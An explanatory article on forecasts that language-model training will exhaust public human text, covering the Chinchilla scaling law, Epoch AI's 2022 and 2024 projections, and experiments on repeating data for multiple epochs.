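# Data repetition, overtraining and quality filtering in forecasts of a text shortage

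## The predicted shortage of text and the ideas behind it

A large language model is a computer program that learns to write by predicting text, nearly all of it written by people. Developers have kept making these models larger and training them on more text, and by 2022 some researchers were asking when the text would run out. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the inputs to machine learning, produced the first detailed forecast. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) compared the growth of training datasets with an estimate of all the good text available. By their central estimates, the datasets would outgrow the supply in 2024.

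A forecast of this kind needs estimates of supply (how much usable text exists) and demand (how much text a developer wants for a single model). The demand estimate relies on a formula that DeepMind researchers published in March 2022.

### Tokens, parameters, epochs and loss

Before a model processes a text, a separate program splits it into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. In English a token averages about 0.8 of a word, so a book of 100,000 words is roughly 125,000 tokens. The model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it. During training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model processes during training, counting repeats.

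The loss measures how badly the model predicts, so lower is better. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over many tokens. With natural logarithms, a loss of 1.94 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 14%. Researchers usually care about held-out loss, which they measure on text the model did not see in training, because a model can get a low loss on its training text by memorising it.

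An epoch is one pass through the training data. A developer who has 1 trillion unique tokens (U) and trains for four epochs trains on 4 trillion tokens in total (D). Hardly anyone needed this distinction in 2022. According to *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023), most large language models until then had been trained for a single epoch, so U and D were equal and "dataset size" could mean either.

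### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how a developer with a fixed budget of computation should divide it between a bigger model and more text. Computation here means the number of arithmetic operations in the training run (FLOP), and a simple approximation gives it:

C ≈ 6ND

Making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating the corrections to the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six. Hoffmann and colleagues compared this estimate with a detailed count for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and the results differed by no more than 10%.

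The standard advice at the time, from a 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues, was to use ten times the compute to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers largely followed it, training models of very different sizes on about 300 billion tokens each. The DeepMind group trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens each, and reached a different conclusion. The group attributes part of the disagreement to the length of the training schedule. Training takes large steps at first and smaller ones later, on a schedule fixed in advance, and the 2020 study used one schedule length for every model. A model measured partway through a long schedule performs worse than one trained on a schedule that ends at that point, and this skewed the comparison in favour of large models.

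Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their runs in a formula for the loss:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The term A/N^α is the loss added by the model's finite size, and it shrinks as the model grows. The term B/D^β is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text, and it shrinks with more tokens. Fitting the formula gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

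DeepMind's earlier model Gopher shows how the terms trade off. It had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives a model-size penalty of about 0.05 and a text penalty of about 0.25, five times as large. DeepMind then used roughly the same compute to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. These changes raise the model-size penalty to 0.08 but cut the text penalty to 0.16, lowering the predicted loss from 1.99 to 1.94. Chinchilla also did better in practice, scoring 67.6% on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%.

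Minimising the loss L for a fixed compute C gives the best model size and the best number of training tokens as powers of C. If α and β are about equal, both powers are about one half, so parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate and the ratio between them stays constant. This is the well-known ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter. GPT-3 and Gopher used between 1 and 2.

The ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter is less certain than its fame suggests. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split between model size and training data in three ways, which gave 11.0, 13.4 and 43.5 trillion tokens for a model of 520 billion parameters. The highest figure comes from their fitted formula, while the usual 20:1 is close to the lowest and so implies the least demand for text at large sizes. The error ranges on the formula's exponents were only 0.001 wide, which is very narrow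 for a few hundred runs. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reconstructed part of the data and re-examined both the constants and the ranges. As the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, 20:1 only minimises training loss for a fixed training budget, and a developer who also has to pay for running the model may want a different split.

### Why text began to look scarce

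The largest dense model of early 2022, MT-NLG, had 530 billion parameters. In a dense model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model of this size needs about 11 trillion tokens (530 billion × 20 = 10.6 trillion), which Muennighoff and colleagues put at more than 30 terabytes of text. MT-NLG was trained on 270 billion tokens, about a fortieth as many.

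DeepMind's own collection, MassiveText, filled about 10.5 terabytes, including computer code. The sampling shares that Hoffmann and colleagues list imply that it held somewhat more than 2 trillion unique tokens. One of the best-equipped laboratories in the field therefore had perhaps a fifth of the tokens that a model of an already existing size would properly need. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with 1 trillion parameters would need 21 trillion tokens, and one with 10 trillion parameters would need 216 trillion.

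The general rule follows from putting the ratio into the compute formula. If N = D/20, then C = 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3D², and the best dataset size is

D = √(C/0.3)

Under the square-root rule, a hundred times more compute therefore calls for ten times more text. The 2020 advice called for only about 3.2 times more text over the same increase in compute, and from a much lower starting point. The forecasters assumed that the stock of high-quality text grows by only about 4% a year. At that rate, demand grows faster than supply if compute grows by more than about 8% a year, and compute was growing far faster than that.

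### The forecast of 2022

*Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), Epoch's summary of its research, credits an earlier blog essay, "chinchilla's wild implications", with the argument that training data would soon be the bottleneck. Epoch's researchers added predicted dates to that argument.

"Will we run out of data?" (2022) projected demand in two ways. One projection continued the past growth of datasets. The other used a forecast of available compute to calculate the Chinchilla-optimal dataset size for each year. The paper included this second projection because the historical trend seemed to owe a lot to an abnormal decade of growth in compute. For supply, it distinguished a large stock of low-quality text, which included nearly everything people put online, from a small stock of high-quality text that developers preferred.

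Villalobos and colleagues estimated the stock of high-quality text by adding up its sources. For scientific papers they took about 170 million documents at 6,000 words each, which gives 0.6 to 1 trillion words. Digitised books came to 0.6 to 1.8 trillion words, based partly on a count of 10 to 30 million e-books and partly on a figure for yearly publishing that they say in the appendix they distrust. Public code came to the equivalent of 0.3 to 4.2 trillion words. These three sources made up between 30% and 50% of the good training sets of the day, so the researchers scaled up the sum to allow for the rest, which was mainly web text. Their central estimate was 9 trillion words, with a range from 4.6 to 17 trillion. At 0.8 words per token that is about 11 trillion tokens. Later accounts round it to 10 trillion tokens, with half from curated sources, the top of the original 30–50% range.

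By the formula above, a stock of 10 trillion tokens is enough for a model of 500 billion parameters and about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, some fifty times Chinchilla's budget. The first version of the paper gives these dates for the stocks running out, as medians with 90% intervals:

| Stock of text | If datasets keep growing as before | If datasets follow compute |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality | 2024.5 (2023.55 to 2025.75) | 2024.1 (2023.2 to 2025.3) |
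| Low-quality | 2032.4 (2028.4 to 2039.2) | 2040.5 (2034.6 to 2048.9) |

The table shows why later papers date the forecast differently from its 2022 abstract. Muennighoff and colleagues report it as "by the year 2024", and Epoch's researchers later described it that way too, but the abstract has "before 2026". The first phrase matches the medians, which fall in early and mid 2024, and the second matches the upper ends of the intervals, the later of which is autumn 2025. The paper's list of takeaways gives a wider range, 2023 to 2027. The intervals are a better test of the forecast than the medians because, under the forecast, the shortage was as likely to come after the median as before it.

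The intervals for the date when text runs out are only about two years wide, even though the estimated stock ranges from 5 trillion to 17 trillion words. Demand grows exponentially, so a stock more than three times larger lasts only a little longer. For the same reason, a modest error in the estimated stock could not have moved the date far, but an error of ten or thirty times could have.

Villalobos and colleagues were also less alarmed than their predicted dates might suggest. They call it unrealistic to assume that trends in data use and production will continue without major gains in data efficiency, and they estimate about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the scaling of models by 2040. That estimate is a considered guess, averaged from a poll of members of Epoch's team, and not an output of the model. From the start, they distinguished running out of one category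 of text from being unable to scale models further.

### Two assumptions about the supply

The stock of 10 trillion tokens limits training only if a model uses each token once. Researchers followed this practice more from habit than from evidence. Hoffmann and colleagues describe their scaling runs as covering less than one epoch and leave repetition to future work, so their scaling law doesn't show whether a second reading of the same text is worth as much as the first. Their own flagship model, Chinchilla, had already repeated some data on a small scale. Over its 1.4 trillion training tokens, it went through Wikipedia 3.4 times and its main web collection 1.24 times. Galactica, a model trained mostly on scientific text, took 4.25 epochs and kept improving on held-out text throughout. But as Muennighoff and colleagues observe, nobody had trained an equivalent model on fresh text for comparison,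 so it remained unknown how much worse repeated text was than fresh text. Some researchers advised against reusing data at all.

The other assumption is that web text is inferior to curated text such as books and papers. The forecasters estimated the stock of high-quality text by counting books, papers and code, then dividing by the share of those sources in existing datasets. They didn't count good web pages directly, so the amount of web text in the estimate depended on how many books there were. In the same appendix, they estimate that the indexed web, meaning the pages that search engines list, contains 10 trillion to 1,000 trillion words. Even the low end of that range exceeds the whole high-quality stock. If a filter could pick out web pages that teach a model as well as books do, the stock would no longer be tied to the number of books and could grow by a large factor. The forecasters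 anticipated this to some extent, since their summary lists learned methods of extracting high-quality data from low-quality sources among the possible ways to avoid a shortage.

Experiments in 2023 tested both assumptions. The revised forecast, *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), dropped both and moved the central date to 2028. The two corrections multiply, because the additional text now considered acceptable can also be repeated. The compute a training run can use efficiently grows with the square of the dataset, so ten times as much data supports a training run with a hundred times the compute, provided that repeated or filtered tokens are as useful as the fresh, curated ones they replace.

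## How the 2024 forecast was calculated

In 2022, Epoch's researchers estimated the supply of good text from the number of books, papers and code files. For the June 2024 revision, Villalobos and colleagues started from the web instead. They estimated how much text search engines index, removed the share that would not help a model, and multiplied the remainder to allow for repetition, which gave the effective stock. They then projected the growth of training datasets to find the year of full use, when a single training run would use a dataset as large as the effective stock.

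### Counting the text on the web

The estimate begins with the number of pages in Google's index, which Villalobos and colleagues worked out from search results for single words. Suppose a word appears on one in a thousand pages of a large sample, and Google reports 300 million results for it. If the word is just as common in the whole index, the index holds about 300 billion pages. The researchers repeated this for 100 words, from common to rare, and took the word frequencies from RefinedWeb, a large collection of cleaned web pages. The median estimate was 250 billion pages, but estimates varied a lot from word to word, and the 95% interval runs from 100 billion to 1,200 billion. Google's interface for programmers gives about twice as many results as its ordinary search page, and the researchers used the higher counts.

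For the amount of text on a page they turned to Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies most open training sets. Its average page held about 6,100 bytes of plain text in 2013 and 8,200 in 2021, and the researchers settled on 7,000. They took a token to be 4 bytes, with a range from 2 to 5. The raw stock in any year is then

pages × bytes per page × tokens per byte × (1 + g)^(years since 2024)

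where g is the yearly growth of the stock. For 2024, the central values give 250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4, or about 440 trillion tokens. The published median is higher, at 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. It comes from a simulation that draws each input at random from its range. The ranges for pages and for tokens per byte both extend further above their central values than below them, which probably explains the difference.

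The growth rate was harder to estimate. Google's index has fluctuated around a stable average for a decade, although people publish new pages every day. Old pages may be vanishing about as fast as new ones appear, since studies find that between 2% and 16% of links break each year. Google may also be keeping its index at a fixed size and dropping the least useful pages. Internet traffic grew by 24% in 2016, but most traffic comes from people reading and watching, so the researchers treated 24% as a ceiling. They chose a range of 0% to 10% a year. An error in this range would change the forecast little, because growth of 20% a year instead of 10% for ten years would make the stock 2.4 times larger, and datasets were growing by that factor every year.

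As a check, the researchers also estimated the stock from the number of people online. They estimated that people uploaded 180 trillion to 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024, scaled this figure by the number of internet users in each of the other years, and added up the years. The total was 3,100 trillion tokens, about six times the estimate for the indexed web. It includes text behind logins, which search engines cannot reach, so it serves as an upper bound.

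### From raw text to effective stock

Much of the raw stock is of little use for training. To decide how much to keep, Villalobos and colleagues relied on two filtering experiments from 2023. In the first, models trained on RefinedWeb, a set of 5 trillion tokens built from Common Crawl alone, did better than models trained on curated collections. In the second, Marion and colleagues cut Common Crawl to 20% of its original size with ordinary filters, then found that models did best on half of what was left, or 10% of the original. From these results, Villalobos and colleagues estimated with 95% confidence that 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text (web text without its repeated copies) would remain after filtering.

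The forecast applied that survival rate to the raw stock, however, which counts distinct pages, and many of those pages may carry the same passages. The calculation adjusts for quality and for repeated training, but not for copied text, so any duplication that the survival rate doesn't already cover makes the estimate too high.

To account for repetition, the researchers used the scaling law of Muennighoff and colleagues, which converts a run on repeated text into the amount of fresh text that would give an equally good model. They interpreted this law to mean that repetition could make a dataset worth at most 3 to 15 times its size. They cut the upper figure to 5 because later epochs add less and less, and a 15-fold gain would take a very long and wasteful training run. The range of 3 to 5 therefore depends partly on a judgment about what developers would be willing to pay for.

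The central result can be reproduced by taking the midpoint of each range on a ratio scale, which is 20% for the survival rate (10% to 40%) and about 3.9 for the repetition multiplier (3 to 5). Taking 20% of 510 trillion leaves 102 trillion unique tokens, and multiplying by 3.9 gives an effective stock of about 400 trillion. The survival rate is the less certain of the two adjustments, because its range covers a factor of four while the range for repetition covers less than a factor of two.

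### Projecting the demand for text

The researchers kept both of their 2022 methods for projecting demand. To extend the historical trend, they fitted a straight line to the logarithm of dataset size over time, using about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024 from Epoch's database of notable machine learning models. Datasets had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year (0.38 orders of magnitude), with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 3.0 (0.27 to 0.48 orders of magnitude). The largest datasets of 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens, so the trend would pass 1,000 trillion by the end of the decade.

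The other projection converted a forecast of training compute into dataset sizes with the Chinchilla ratio:

D = √(20C/6)

This is the square-root rule from the Chinchilla law, which gives compute as C = 6D²/20. The compute forecast came from earlier work by Epoch AI, which had found that training compute was doubling every six months. At that rate compute quadruples in a year, and because dataset size grows with the square root of compute, the dataset doubles, slightly slower than the historical growth of 2.4 times a year. Epoch AI also warned that compute could not keep up this pace for many years, because spending on it would far outgrow the economy. Once compute growth slows, demand for text grows more slowly too, so this projection allows for much later dates than the historical one.

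Villalobos and colleagues then combined the two projections with equal weight. In 2022 they had reported the projections separately, so readers had to choose between them. Equal weighting favors neither projection, and the final uncertainty includes the disagreement between them.

The two projections measure slightly different quantities. The researchers define dataset size as the number of tokens in the dataset and warn against confusing it with the number a model sees in training, so the historical trend tracks unique tokens (U). The Chinchilla formula gives training tokens (D), and the effective stock also includes an allowance for repetition. The difference didn't matter while developers trained for a single epoch. But a developer who trained for four epochs on all 102 trillion unique tokens would have used the full effective stock, while a chart of unique dataset sizes would still show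 only a quarter of it in use.

### The dates and the two figures for the stock

The combined projection reaches the effective stock in 2028 at the median, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. A short calculation gives nearly the same median. Starting in 2024 and growing 2.4 times a year, a 40-fold increase from 10 trillion tokens to 400 trillion takes 4.2 years. These dates assume that developers keep to the Chinchilla ratio, and the dates are earlier if developers overtrain.

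The new interval is about six years wide. The 2022 forecast's interval for high-quality text was only about two years wide, even though it was meant to capture 90% of the probability and the new one only 80%. Uncertainty about the stock explains less than half of the new width. In the blog post that accompanied the paper, Villalobos and colleagues give a 90% interval for the effective stock of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens, and datasets that grow by a factor of 2.4 a year would go from the bottom of that range to the top in 2.6 years. Most of the rest must come from uncertainty about demand. If the stock is 400 trillion tokens, datasets would use all of it in 2027 at the upper end of the historical growth rate and in about 2030 at the lower end. A slowdown in compute growth would push the date later still.

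The post puts the central estimate of the effective stock at 300 trillion tokens, whereas the main chart of the paper has about 400 trillion at the point of full use. Both documents say that the corresponding training run would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. The compute formula shows which stock fits:

- 300 trillion tokens: C = 6 × (3 × 10^14)² / 20 = 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP
- 400 trillion tokens: C = 6 × (4 × 10^14)² / 20 = 4.8 × 10^28 FLOP

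The compute figure therefore corresponds to 400 trillion tokens, which would train a model of 20 trillion parameters at the Chinchilla ratio. The 300 trillion figure may describe the stock in 2024 and the 400 trillion figure the stock in 2028, which would imply growth of about 7.5% a year, within the assumed range. But the inputs for 2024 already multiply to about 400 trillion, so the smaller figure may just be a rounder summary of a very wide distribution. The difference hardly affects the date, since datasets grow from 300 trillion to 400 trillion tokens in about four months, but it changes the compute by almost a factor of two.

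Fortune (2024) reported the result as a projection that companies would exhaust the supply of public text between 2026 and 2032. It also quoted Tamay Besiroglu, one of the paper's authors, who compared this to a "literal gold rush" that uses up a finite resource. Developers do take the easiest text first, as in a gold rush, but training does not use text up. Once the whole stock had been used, every developer could still train on it again, but datasets could no longer grow by adding more public human text.

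The forecast of full use also assumes that a developer can obtain everything Google indexes. Common Crawl contains about 75 billion distinct web addresses, and the researchers estimate its raw stock at 130 trillion tokens, a quarter of their estimate for the indexed web. A developer with only Common Crawl would reach full use about a year and a half sooner.

### Why the date moved from 2024 to 2028

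In April 2024, shortly before the new forecast appeared, Quach (2024) reported in *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* that a Stanford study had made headlines with the old date, predicting that the largest models could run out of new text by the end of that year. The study's leader told Quach that he did not expect AI companies to feel the shortage until at least the end of the decade.

In their post, Villalobos and colleagues trace the revision to two findings. Carefully filtered web text had turned out to be as good as curated text or better, which made their estimate of the high-quality stock 5 times larger. Models could also train on the same text for several epochs with little loss, which added a further factor of 2 to 5. Converting such factors into time takes one formula. If the stock becomes m times larger and datasets grow by 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, full use moves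 back by

years gained = log₁₀(m) / 0.38

A stock 5 times larger would therefore last about 1.8 years longer, and one 2 times larger about 0.8 years longer. These figures are calculated from Epoch's growth rate and do not appear in the post. They assume that the stock stays constant while datasets grow. If the stock also grew by 10% a year, the top of the assumed range, a fivefold increase would add about 2.1 years.

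The factors in the post don't fully explain the revision. Multiplying the old stock of 10 trillion tokens by 5 and then by 2 to 5 gives 100 trillion to 250 trillion, which is less than either published figure for the new stock. The calculation in the paper implies larger factors. Its middle values leave 102 trillion unique tokens after filtering, about 10 times the old stock rather than 5, and its range for repetition starts at 3 rather than 2. A factor of 5 for web text would fit only the bottom of the paper's survival range, where a tenth of the raw stock remains after filtering.

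| Cause of the revision | Factor in the post | Years gained | Factor in the paper's calculation | Years gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered web text | 5 | 1.8 | about 10 | 2.6 |
| Repetition | 2 to 5 | 0.8 to 1.8 | 3 to 5 | 1.3 to 1.8 |
| Both | 10 to 25 | 2.6 to 3.7 | 30 to 50 | 3.9 to 4.5 |

The factors from the paper's calculation account for the whole shift of about four years, while the factors in the post leave up to a year and a half of it unexplained. With the larger factors, filtered web text moved the date more than repetition did.

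This split attributes the entire shift to supply, which is reasonable because the estimate of demand barely changed. The 2022 projection had datasets reaching about 10 trillion tokens in 2024, which was then the estimated stock, and the 2024 projection starts from datasets of about that size. Epoch's researchers had greatly underestimated how much text would be good enough to include in those datasets.

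### Why more text buys so little time

Having 40 times more text postpones full use by only four years because the largest dataset grows by a factor of 2.4 each year, doubling in about nine and a half months. It takes up 42% of the stock one year before full use, 17% two years before, and only 3% four years before. In 2024, the supply of text could therefore be many times larger than any existing dataset and still be four years from full use.

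To delay full use of the stock by one year, the stock has to be 2.4 times as large. A two-year delay takes 5.8 times the original stock, and a three-year delay takes 13.8 times. The length of the delay also depends on the growth rate. A fivefold increase in the stock delays full use by 2.6 years at the slow end of the historical estimate, but by only 1.5 years at the fast end.

By the same formula, some of the doubtful inputs have little effect on the forecast date. English pages make up about 45% of Common Crawl, but another estimate puts English at only 20% of the web's content. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that if the lower figure is right and Common Crawl is unrepresentative, the true stock could be up to 2.25 times larger. That would move the date by less than a year. They also expect Google's index to match the size of the whole indexed web only to within a factor of 2 to 5, and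 an error of that size would move the date by 0.8 to 1.8 years.

Using private text would not delay a shortage for long either. The researchers estimated how much text Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and Reddit hold, and divided each figure by the platform's share of web traffic to estimate the total for the whole web. The four estimates ranged from 140 trillion to 3,000 trillion tokens, with a geometric mean of 760 trillion. They estimated that adding this text would delay full use by a couple of years, and that adding instant messages, which may total more than 1,000 trillion tokens, would delay it by less than another year. They doubt that developers will use such material at scale, because it raises legal and privacy problems and belongs to competing companies.

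The 2024 forecast counts an image or a second of video as 30 tokens of text, which puts the world's images at 300 trillion tokens and its video at 1,350 trillion. The value of 30 is a compromise between an estimate that an image holds as much information as three tokens and the hundreds of tokens that image models often use per image. People could produce far more video than they do now, though. If all the camera sensors made in 2020 recorded without a break, in one year they could produce a thousand times as much video as is now on the web.

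In a later study of whether scaling could continue through 2030, Epoch AI allowed more for such sources and suggested that images, video and audio might triple the data available for training. By the formula above, tripling the data adds 1.3 years. The study's overall estimate for 2030 is 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens, enough for training runs of 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. Because compute grows with the square of the data, a fiftyfold range in data becomes a range of more than three thousandfold in compute. However, datasets growing 2.4 times a year would go from the low end of the data range to the high end in about four and a half years.

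### What the forecasters expected after full use

Villalobos and colleagues argue that public human text "cannot sustain scaling beyond this decade", but they did not expect progress to stop when that text ran short. They describe several ways around the constraint. The one whose effect they could calculate was undertraining, in which developers keep enlarging the model but not the dataset.

Undertraining can lower the loss only so far. The part of the loss that a developer can reduce is A/N^α + B/D^β, so if the amount of text, D, cannot grow, increasing the model size, N, shrinks only the first term. With the constants the researchers used, the two terms are of similar size when a developer splits compute optimally between model size and data, so even an infinitely large model would remove only about half of the reducible loss. They also note that under optimal scaling this loss falls roughly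 as C^(−0.15), where C is compute. Halving it by increasing both text and model size would therefore take about 2^(1/0.15), or 100 times the compute.

This rough calculation agrees with their simulation. With the dataset fixed at 300 trillion tokens, they found that undertraining could deliver gains equivalent to at most two orders of magnitude of normal scaling. Achieving those gains would take two to three orders of magnitude more compute, which they expected to support 3 to 6 more years of progress, at a falling rate, before a plateau. That is about as long as the whole postponement from 2024 to 2028. Undertraining would also be expensive, because larger models cost more per answer, and the estimate assumes that compute keeps growing quickly at a time when Epoch's earlier work expected spending to reach limits.

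The researchers thought that progress beyond 2030 would require new methods, such as training on synthetic data (text written by AI systems), learning from other kinds of data, and learning more from each token. In mid-2024 they wrote that synthetic data had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow areas such as mathematics and coding. They still expected the search for new methods to succeed, because laboratories spent far more on compute than on data, and a shortage would reverse that. Villalobos and colleagues had made a related argument in 2022. Unlabelled text had never been scarce, they reasoned, so researchers had not tried very hard to use it efficiently, and easy improvements probably remained.

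Others also thought a shortage of data was unlikely to halt scaling. The paper cites Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who in 2023 estimated a 10% chance that scaling would stagnate for lack of data. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projected that the largest models of 2030 would use 1,000 times as much compute as the largest existing models. Under the Chinchilla ratio, that would require about 32 times as much data. The researchers thought this data might be hard to find, but that synthetic and non-text data should make the problem "surmountable".

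## The first measurements of what a repeated token is worth

The forecast's multiplier of 3 to 5 for repeated text is based on experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues. They trained more than 400 models with up to 8.7 billion parameters, each on up to 900 billion tokens.

The researchers studied the return on repetition, which is how much a model gains from another pass over old text compared with the same amount of fresh text. They also studied allocation, which is how a developer who has run out of new text should divide extra compute between more epochs and more parameters. The forecast uses only the answer about return, but both answers come from a single fit and are hard to separate.

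### Four epochs compared with one

The main runs used C4, a cleaned collection of English web pages. To measure the return on repeated data, the researchers fixed the model size and the number of training tokens (D) and varied only how many of those tokens were unique. They used models of 2.8, 4.2 and 8.7 billion parameters, trained on 55, 84 and 178 billion tokens respectively, which is close to the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters. Each size had eight settings, from one epoch to 44.

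Each smaller dataset was a subset of the larger ones, so runs with less unique text did not introduce different text. The researchers always repeated the whole dataset, shuffled it after each epoch, and matched the learning-rate schedule to the length of the run. They judged the models by their loss on held-out text.

The 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than the one trained for a single epoch on 178 billion tokens. The researchers also tested the models on 19 language tasks, with scores scaled so that random guessing would score zero. The 8.7-billion-parameter models averaged 26.2 after one epoch, 26.8 after four, 22.4 after 14 and 18.3 after 44. Each of these results comes from a single run, but the 2.8-billion-parameter models, with five runs per setting, showed much the same pattern (20.9, 20.6, 19.2 and 14.1).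 So did models trained on OSCAR, a noisier web collection.

The 0.5% increase in loss understates the harm from repetition, because most of the loss is unavoidable. In the researchers' fit for C4, the total loss is about 2.19, of which 1.87 is unavoidable. An increase of 0.5% is about 0.011, or 3% of the part a developer can reduce. Under the single-epoch law, a model of this size would reach the same loss with a little under 150 billion fresh tokens. Four passes over 44 billion tokens were therefore worth somewhat more than three times that many fresh tokens. This conversion is rough because the 0.5% is rounded.

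### The formula for effective data

To predict the loss of runs they had not tried, Muennighoff and colleagues needed a rule for how repeated text loses value. They assumed that each pass is worth a fixed fraction δ less than the pass before. If R is the number of repetitions (epochs minus one), the effective data D′ is a shrinking series:

D′ = U + (1 − δ)U + (1 − δ)²U + … + (1 − δ)^R U

The repeated passes add up to U × ((1 − δ)/δ) × (1 − (1 − δ)^R). Writing R\* for (1 − δ)/δ, and using the fact that (1 − δ)^R is close to e^(−R/R\*) when δ is small, gives

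D′ = U + U·R\*(1 − e^(−R/R\*))

D′ then replaces D in the Chinchilla formula for the loss. With one epoch, R is zero and the formula reduces to the original. The researchers fitted it to 182 runs and found R\* = 15.4, so each pass is worth about 6% less than the one before.

With R\* rounded to 15, four epochs (R = 3) give 1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−0.2)) = 3.7 times the unique text. The other values follow in the same way:

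| Epochs | Effective data | Average value of a training token, relative to a fresh one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0U | 100% |
| 2 | 2.0U | 98% |
| 4 | 3.7U | 93% |
| 8 | 6.6U | 82% |
| 16 | 10.5U | 66% |
| 32 | 14.1U | 44% |
| no limit | 16U | approaches 0% |

Muennighoff and colleagues loosely describe R\* as a half-life. More exactly, after 15 repetitions the repeated tokens have been worth 63% as much as fresh ones on average, and another pass adds about 37% as much as fresh text would. They conclude that repetition brings meaningful gains up to about 16 epochs and very little after that.

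The formula accounts for 78% of the variation in loss among the fitted runs, against 14% for the unmodified Chinchilla law, which treats repeated tokens as fresh. In the formula, the benefit of repetition can only level off, but in some experiments the loss went back up. Models trained for 44 epochs got worse partway through training, and the formula badly underestimates their final loss. Small models trained on 100 million tokens got worse at around 200 epochs and then improved again. The researchers left most such runs out of the fit, reasoning that a developer can stop training once the gains end.

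The lower rows of the table therefore show what repetition would be worth if it never did any harm. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) drops this assumption and adds an overfitting penalty that grows with repetition, and grows faster for larger models and smaller datasets.

### Extra parameters lose value faster than extra epochs

In the allocation experiments, Muennighoff and colleagues fixed the unique text at 100 million, 400 million or 1.5 billion tokens and varied everything else. Under the Chinchilla law, the optimal model for a single pass over 100 million tokens has about 7 million parameters. The lowest loss came from models with 20 to 60 times as many parameters, trained for 20 to 60 times as many epochs, at roughly 7,000 times the compute. A developer with very little text and plenty of compute can therefore get far more out of the text than a single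 pass would, though the gain takes a disproportionate amount of compute.

The researchers modeled the value of excess parameters with the same kind of decay as the value of repeated tokens. Parameters beyond the number that suits the unique text are worth less and less. The fitted constant is 5.3 for these parameters and 15.4 for repeated text, so extra parameters lose their value about three times as fast. A developer who is short of text should therefore put more of any new compute into epochs than into a larger model.

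Muennighoff and colleagues tested this advice with 25 billion unique tokens and a fixed amount of compute. A model with 6.3 billion parameters trained for 9.7 epochs reached a lower loss than the one with 8.7 billion parameters trained for seven, and scored 25.9 on the language tasks against 23.5. The same reasoning suggests that the largest Galactica model was too big. It had 120 billion parameters and was trained for 4.25 epochs on 106 billion unique tokens, whereas the formula favours about 40 billion parameters and nearly 13 epochs. Its developers stopped training when held-out loss rose at the start of the fifth epoch. Muennighoff and colleagues saw similar rises at the start of epochs in their own runs, but the loss soon fell again.

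The decay of extra parameters also explains why the four-epoch run did slightly worse than expected from 3.7U of effective data. With 44 billion unique tokens, the fitted law counts only about 2.2 billion parameters at full value, and the model had 8.7 billion. With the published constants, the full law predicts a loss about 0.7% higher than with fresh text, close to the measured 0.5%. Repeated tokens account for only 0.2 percentage points of the predicted increase, and surplus parameters account for the rest. Both effects raise the loss when a developer keeps the same model and replaces fresh text with repeats, but the effective-data formula includes only the effect of the repeated tokens.

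### How the ceiling became the forecast's multiplier

Villalobos and colleagues took limits of 3 and 15 from this work. The 15 is R\*, although the strict ceiling is 1 + R\*, or about 16. Muennighoff and colleagues do not give a limit of 3, but it may come from an alternative fit in their appendix, in which extra parameters keep their full value and only repeated text decays. In that fit R\* is 2.9, so the ceiling is 3.9U and four epochs are worth 2.9U.

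The alternative fits the runs only slightly less well, accounting for 74% of the variation instead of 78%, even though the two versions' ceilings differ by a factor of four. The experiments establish that repeating data for a few epochs does little harm. They constrain the ceiling much less tightly, because its value depends on how much of the damage the fit assigns to surplus parameters.

The forecasters cut the upper figure to 5, which made the multiplier much safer than the ceiling it came from. By the main formula, a threefold gain takes about three epochs and a fivefold gain takes between five and six. A fifteenfold gain would take about 42 epochs, close to the point where the experimental runs failed. Villalobos and colleagues report that developers typically trained for one to four epochs at the time, so the forecasters' range is only slightly more optimistic than existing practice.

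The forecast also stays close to the proportions that Muennighoff and colleagues tested. At full use, a model of about 20 trillion parameters is trained for roughly four epochs on 102 trillion unique tokens. That is about five unique tokens per parameter, the same ratio as for the 8.7-billion-parameter model. But the forecast's model and dataset are both about 2,300 times larger, so applying R\* to them is a very long extrapolation.

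### Adding code and relaxing the filters

Muennighoff and colleagues also looked for ways to enlarge a dataset without new prose. In one set of runs, they replaced part of C4 with Python code while keeping the total at 84 billion tokens. A model with 4.2 billion parameters scored 22.1 on the language tasks with no code, 23.8 with 50% code and 19.3 with 90% code. Much of the gain at 50% came from bAbI, a set of puzzles that require keeping track of people and objects in a short story. Models trained only on C4, whose creators had removed anything resembling code, scored zero on it. Without bAbI, the average was 23.4 with no code and 23.8 with 50% code, so the code hardly changed performance on the other tasks.

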